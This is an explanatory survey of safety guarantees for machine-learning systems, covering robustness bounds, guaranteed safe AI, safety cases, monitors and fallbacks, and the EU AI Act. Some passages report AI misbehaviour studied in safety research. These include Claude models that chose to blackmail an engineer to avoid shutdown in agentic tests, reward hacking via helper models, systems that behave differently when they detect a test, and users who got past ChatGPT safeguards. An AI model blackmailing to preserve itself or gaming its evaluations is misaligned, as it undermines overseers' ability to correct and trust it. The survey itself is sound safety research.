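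In the experiments, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese, or for keys that open chests. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% of them to be distinguishing in two of the three tasks, and about 1% in the third. The most advanced regret-based method worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. However, it used the exact best reward for each level, which is rarely available outside toy problems. In the keys-and-chests task, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it used an estimate instead. The theorem also requires that the set of levels include the rare ones and that the reward be correct on them. An adversary that cannot find or create a distinguishing level cannot correct the goal.

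### From single answers to long sequences of actions

Most of the certificates described earlier concern one input and one output, whereas the harm an agent does also depends on what happens after that output. An AI hospital assistant might order one drug on Monday at a cardiologist's request and another on Thursday at a surgeon's. Each order could be a correct response to its request, but the two drugs could still be dangerous together. A proof that rewording either request would not change the order does not establish that the drugs are safe together.

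To cover outcomes, a guarantee needs a model of the world, and that model may be wrong. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality over $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n .$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$, the bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step. The true probability may be much higher than the bound, since many errors in a model do no harm, but the developer can't count on that.

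### Narrow and broad training of Claude

Language models that use tools have shown a related gap. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines tests in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, acts as an agent in a fictional dilemma, including one where it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour had consisted of conversations without tools. Similar training had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but Claude 4 sometimes chose blackmail when it acted as an agent.

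Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs, averaged over three tests. Training it on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the tests, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced this to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

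Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, whereas in the test the assistant itself has to act. This dataset matched the best result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model also did better in the broader audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither was aimed at blackmail.

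These experiments show that a developer can nearly eliminate a failure on one test while leaving related failures in place, and the test then becomes a poor way to detect them. Kutasov and colleagues still consider narrow training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. The experiments don't show that broader data are sufficient, because the quality of the answers mattered as well as their distance from the test. Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice dataset to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%. The audits cover a finite list of situations, so the improvement is evidence of wider generalisation but doesn't guarantee it.

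Alignment training data alone may not determine which values a model generalises to. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could still generalise to different values.

### People and systems react

A guarantee usually assumes that the model doesn't influence the deployment distribution. Once people respond to the model, that distribution becomes $P(\theta)$, which depends on the model's parameters $\theta$. A worst-case bound still holds if the set of distributions it covers contains $P(\theta)$, but to choose such a set, the developer has to predict how people will respond.

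Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without help from its test driver. This is evidence of a low failure rate in the same conditions. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the evidence would then no longer apply. A causal model could include an arrow from the car's behaviour to that of other drivers. Estimating the strength of that effect would still require data, which the test drive can't provide because it took place before the effect existed.

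Adversaries deliberately adapt to defences. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months before release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Like the attackers who kept finding new ways to beat defended Go programs, they had good reason to look for cases the defenders had not prepared for.

Pressure can also come from the system that the developer is trying to make safe. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that many alignment proposals use a helper model to train or check a main one. If the helper supplies the training signal, this can lead to reward hacking. The risk is lower when the helper only checks the finished system, because the main model gets no direct reward for fooling it. Even then, a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues see this as a reason testing alone can't rule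 out deception, since the system itself would have detected the difference between test and deployment.

### Large models and open-ended tasks

Exact verification gets harder as models grow. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The billion-parameter image classifiers described earlier have certificates for only one narrow property, and nobody has designed a comparable certificate for "this assistant will not help to harm anyone".

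*Provably Safe AI*, another talk, describes a way to avoid having to verify a large network directly. An automated tool extracts the algorithm the network has learned and rewrites it as ordinary code, and a proof then shows that the code is correct for every input. The example is a network that learned to add numbers. It is unclear whether this would work for a language model, whose abilities may not reduce to a program short enough to specify.

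Causal modelling begins with a list of variables, which can be hard to write. The list might be short for a dosing program, but Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* considers a chatbot whose answers might mislead people. An answer could end up in a private email or a political speech, so the developer doesn't know whose mind, or which part of the world, to model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

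Dalrymple and colleagues accept many of these difficulties and propose a more ambitious kind of guarantee. A "guaranteed safe" AI system has three components besides the AI itself. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

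The design addresses several of the obstacles. The world model covers outcomes over time instead of single answers. The specification is separate from the reward used in training, so a verifier could reject a harmful plan from an agent that had learned the wrong goal. The verifier could also check each proposed output without analysing the network that produced it, which avoids the difficulty of verifying a large network.

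Some specifications hold in every possible world. For example, a developer can prove that a dosing program never orders more than 10 milligrams, whatever the patient's condition. The two-world argument doesn't rule out such a proof, because it concerns right answers, and the program can stay within the limit without knowing the right dose. But the limit won't protect a patient who is allergic to the drug. To prove that the program never harms patients, the developer would need a world model that includes allergies.

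Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the lander's software. The proof didn't cover the landing or a defective transistor in the computer. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

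*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If all the model's statements are true, a proof based on them is valid, even though the model can't predict the exact temperature. The guarantee could be a limit on the probability of harm over a short period, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. A monitor would compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler backup system if they diverged.

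This reply works well for temperatures, but human behaviour is harder to bound. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list the ways a person might behave, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier should check them all. This is the worst-case rule of robust optimisation, with the same trade-off. A list that is too short omits what someone actually does, while one that allows almost any behaviour leaves hardly any useful action provably safe. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader asks how anybody would construct such a list for human psychology, and another comment dismisses the idea that useful bounds of this kind are feasible.

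Hatfield-Dodds objects that the world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that it matches reality. Advocates answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI capable of carrying out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument doesn't show that people could check such a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and interpretable.

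Part of the dispute is about how much a proof should be expected to guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson both criticise the idea of proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to humans, which would require far more knowledge of biology than anyone has. A reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that Dalrymple and colleagues mention a narrower goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That seems much more achievable, but it would not cover pathogens that nobody has specified.

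Recent work has moved towards software. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. ARIA dropped a planned phase that would have funded a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary capabilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). In 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reported that the programme's applied work, originally aimed at physical systems, would focus mainly on cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes planned tools that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified products at much greater speed and scale.

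This weakens the objection that proofs take too much expert labour, but faster proofs don't make a world model more accurate. Software is a good place to start because a program's rules are already written down, and Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supports using AI to build verified software. A bank could use such tools to prove that nobody can log in without the right credentials, but an AI agent with those credentials could still send a customer's money to a fraudster.

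## How can a bounded guarantee be used in a safety case?

A guarantee that covers only some conditions can still support a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough for one particular job. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Safety case* (2023), a definition for automated vehicles from Britain's national standards body, BSI, requires only that the system be "acceptably safe", which allows some risk. A safety case for a hospital's diagnostic model would have to state which patients the model will assess, what counts as a failure, how many failures are acceptable, and why the evidence shows that the model stays within that limit.

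### How much of the risk a guarantee removes

Suppose the model fails in at most 0.1% of the cases that its guarantee covers, and 2% of cases fall outside the guarantee. The guarantee gives no information about those 2%, so the bound has to allow for the model failing in all of them:

$$0.98\times0.001+0.02\times1\approx0.021 .$$

The overall failure rate is therefore at most about 2.1%, and uncovered cases account for 95% of that bound. Making the guarantee ten times stricter would lower the bound only to 2.01%, while halving the share of uncovered cases would lower it to 1.1%. The true failure rate may be far lower, because the model may also work well on many uncovered cases, but showing this requires other evidence.

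The 2% estimate is also subject to distribution shift. If 20 of the hospital's last 1,000 patients fell outside the covered conditions, 2% is a reasonable estimate for similar patients, but the safety case is about next year's patients. If the hospital takes over a retirement community and that share rises to 10%, the bound rises to 10.1%, even though the guarantee is still valid.

The estimate is even harder to make for distributionally robust optimisation, because its guarantees cover a hospital's whole distribution of patients rather than individual patients. The 2% therefore has to be the chance that a hospital's distribution lies outside the set. If a developer has checked ten hospitals and all ten distributions lie inside, the 95% upper confidence limit on that chance is still about 26%, assuming that the next hospital resembles the ten as much as they resemble each other.

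An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures are concentrated on particular inputs. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software failures are systematic and come from the design. A model with a 0.1% failure rate might fail on every patient with one rare condition. A second copy of the model would be useless as a backup for those patients, because it would fail on them too.

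### Searching for the worst plausible change

Before deployment, a developer can look for changes that would make a finished model fail. The method from Thams and colleagues requires data from the training distribution and the model's loss on each record, but no access to the model itself, so an outside auditor could use it. It has four steps:

1. Name the mechanisms that may change, such as how doctors decide whom to test, and the variables that influence each one.
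2. Choose how each mechanism can vary, for example by adding a number $\delta$ to the log-odds of a test, and set a limit on the total size of the changes.
3. Estimate from the training data how the risk responds to small changes.
4. Find the worst change within the limit, and judge whether it could really happen.

The third step approximates the risk by a quadratic formula,

$$R(\delta)\approx R(0)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta ,$$

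where $g$ is the slope of the risk at $\delta=0$ and $H$ its curvature. Both come from averages over the training data. For the testing policy, $g$ depends on whether the model has a higher loss on tested patients than on untested patients with the same disease status. A computer can find the worst $\delta$ for this formula quickly, even with many mechanisms, while the exact problem is generally intractable.

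Thams and colleagues simulate a hospital where half the patients are ill, and doctors test 73% of the ill patients and 27% of the healthy ones. The model's average loss is about 0.54. With $\delta=-2$, doctors test only 27% of the ill and 5% of the healthy, and the loss is about 0.69. With $\delta=2$, they test 95% and 73%, and the loss is about 0.60. If $\delta$ must stay between these values, the worst change is therefore a large cut in testing. The formula correctly identifies this change but overestimates the resulting loss as about 0.75, because it is accurate only for small changes.

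Thams and colleagues also tested a classifier that labels faces as male or female. They used artificial images so that they could generate new ones under any shift and check the method's estimates. Over 100 runs, the worst small shift lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, and the method had predicted 86.3%. In a typical run, the shift lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. Among other changes, it raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young men who were bald from 37.8% to 21.4%, which suggests that the classifier relied partly on baldness. With a size limit four times as large, accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points on average, instead of 3.8.

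The result therefore depends heavily on a limit that someone has to justify from knowledge of the hospital or the population. It is also an estimate, not a proof. The method can't represent a new camera that changes how the same face looks, because it only varies the relations between recorded attributes. Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes, a low worst-case loss can create false confidence.

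### Proving a bound over causal interventions

In *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021) calculate an upper bound that is certain to hold if their causal model is right. The developer supplies a causal network, with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes, and writes the classifier as an exact logical rule. A program combines the two into an arithmetic circuit, a large formula of sums and products that gives the probability of any chosen event, such as a missed diagnosis.

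Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, doctors test 80% of them, and a crude classifier calls a patient ill only if a doctor has ordered a test. The probability that a patient is ill and the classifier misses it is

$$0.1\times(0.8\times0+0.2\times1)=0.02 .$$

To cover every possible testing policy, the method replaces the weighted average in brackets with its largest term:

$$0.1\times\max(0,\,1)=0.1 .$$

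An average can't exceed its largest term, so no testing policy can raise missed diagnoses above 10% of patients. Wang and colleagues prove that the same replacement gives a valid bound in much larger circuits, as long as each circuit deals with a variable's causes before the variable itself. One pass through the circuit covers every possible change to the named mechanisms, including changes that give a variable new causes. The bound may be higher than the true worst case.

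The main example is a car insurer that uses a customer's age, driving history and car model to predict whether a claim will have medical costs above a thousand. Customers who want lower premiums may try to mislead the classifier. The upper bounds in the table are shares of all customers.

| What customers can change | High-cost cases the classifier misses | All high-cost cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
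| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Model of car | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Protective cushioning in the car | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

If customers can hide past accidents, the classifier may miss every high-cost case, because it predicts low costs for anyone without a recorded accident. Removing cushioning can't mislead the classifier, which doesn't use cushioning as an input, but it makes expensive injuries more common. The insurer could respond to hidden accidents by changing the classifier, but it would need to collect new information to deal with removed cushioning.

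The largest classifier in the main tests had 16 inputs, and the largest circuit had about 123 million connections. Building a circuit took at most 77 seconds, and calculating a bound took a few seconds, even for a set of about $10^{36}$ interventions on six variables. Wang and colleagues also searched for specific harmful interventions, which gave them a lower bound on the worst case. The two bounds differed by at most 1.6 percentage points, and in several tests they were equal.

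These sizes are realistic for an insurance rule but far too small for an image classifier with thousands of pixel values. The proof also treats the rest of the causal network as exact. If 15% of patients have the disease instead of 10%, the bound in the hospital example should be 15%. Wang and colleagues leave uncertainty about the probabilities to future work.

### What must accompany the guarantee

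Automated driving offers a model for using bounded guarantees. Developers specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle should work, such as motorways in daylight without fog. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain that safety claims apply only within this domain, so the system has to detect when it leaves.

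The people who run a system need a description of the domain that they can check. A ward manager can check that every patient is between 18 and 80 and that every scan comes from one of five approved machines, but can't tell whether this month's patients lie within a KL ball of radius 0.83 nats. The developer then has to show that these checks keep the hospital inside the set the proof covers. Otherwise the guarantee might not apply even when every check passes.

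The safety case also needs reasons to expect that deployment will stay within the domain, and some of these should come from outside the training data. For example, the hospital's purchasing plans might show that no new scanner will arrive this year. The safety case must also specify who will reassess the model if one does arrive.

Departures from the domain can be hard to detect. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, and a check on the vehicle's location would prevent that problem. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the detector may still misread it because too few training images included it. A monitor that compares each new image with the training data might catch the rare sign. However, a monitor that uses only inputs cannot detect a Y|X-shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because detecting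 it requires outcomes, which may arrive months later.

When the monitor raises an alarm, a safer fallback has to take over. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run machine-learning systems, describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes such a monitor. Unfamiliar input can trigger a safety response that stops an unreliable output from directly affecting the vehicle's behaviour.

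A fallback can greatly reduce the 2.1% bound. Suppose the hospital's monitor flags 90% of the uncovered cases and, by mistake, 5% of the covered ones. Doctors handle every flagged case and fail in 1% of them. The bound becomes

$$0.98\,(0.001+0.05\times0.01)+0.02\,(0.1+0.9\times0.01)\approx0.0037,$$

or about 0.37%. The doctors would have to see about 7% of all patients. The figure of 90% is also hard to establish, because it concerns cases about which the developer has little data. If the monitor catches only half the uncovered cases, the bound is about 1.2%.

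### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

A developer can list the roads, speeds and weather that a car is built for, but a general-purpose assistant accepts almost any request. Khlaaf argues that without a defined set of operating conditions, the risk of general-purpose models is intractable to evaluate because they have so many possible applications. Detecting unfamiliar input is also harder, because almost every long conversation is new in some way. A monitor could raise constant alarms or have to ignore most novelty. A fallback may also be less safe. A car can often pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through moving patient records may leave them in a worse state than before.

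Khlaaf's remedy is to assess a model within a chosen application. For example, a hospital could use a general-purpose model only to rebook appointments and give it no access to prescriptions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents built on language models. The operating domain it describes covers what an agent is permitted to do as well as what it is able to do. A robot might be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, for instance, while hospital policy forbids it at certain hours. The paper treats distribution shift as an open problem, because the check that the agent is inside its domain may itself become unreliable under such a shift.

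Safety cases for advanced general-purpose models have also lacked the numbers needed to calculate residual risk. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own goals. The review found no numerical target for reducing risk and no estimate of the remaining risk. It also recommends following aviation, rail and nuclear energy, where operators keep updating the safety case with evidence such as near misses.

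### What European law requires

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include some used in recruitment and medicine, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and developers may use backup or fail-safe plans for this. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

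Article 15 does not specify how much robustness is appropriate. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes supplementing general standards with field-specific ones that would identify the relevant perturbations and suitable tests. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers developers a compliance checklist, but the numerical threshold for the appropriate level is still an open question in it. A certificate or a worst-case bound could help a developer show compliance, but the developer would have to justify both the set of changes it covers and the acceptable failure rate.

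These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them, partly because the necessary standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a private hospital's patients change but the design of its older model does not, the hospital could end up using the model outside the conditions it was built for without the model becoming subject to Article 15.
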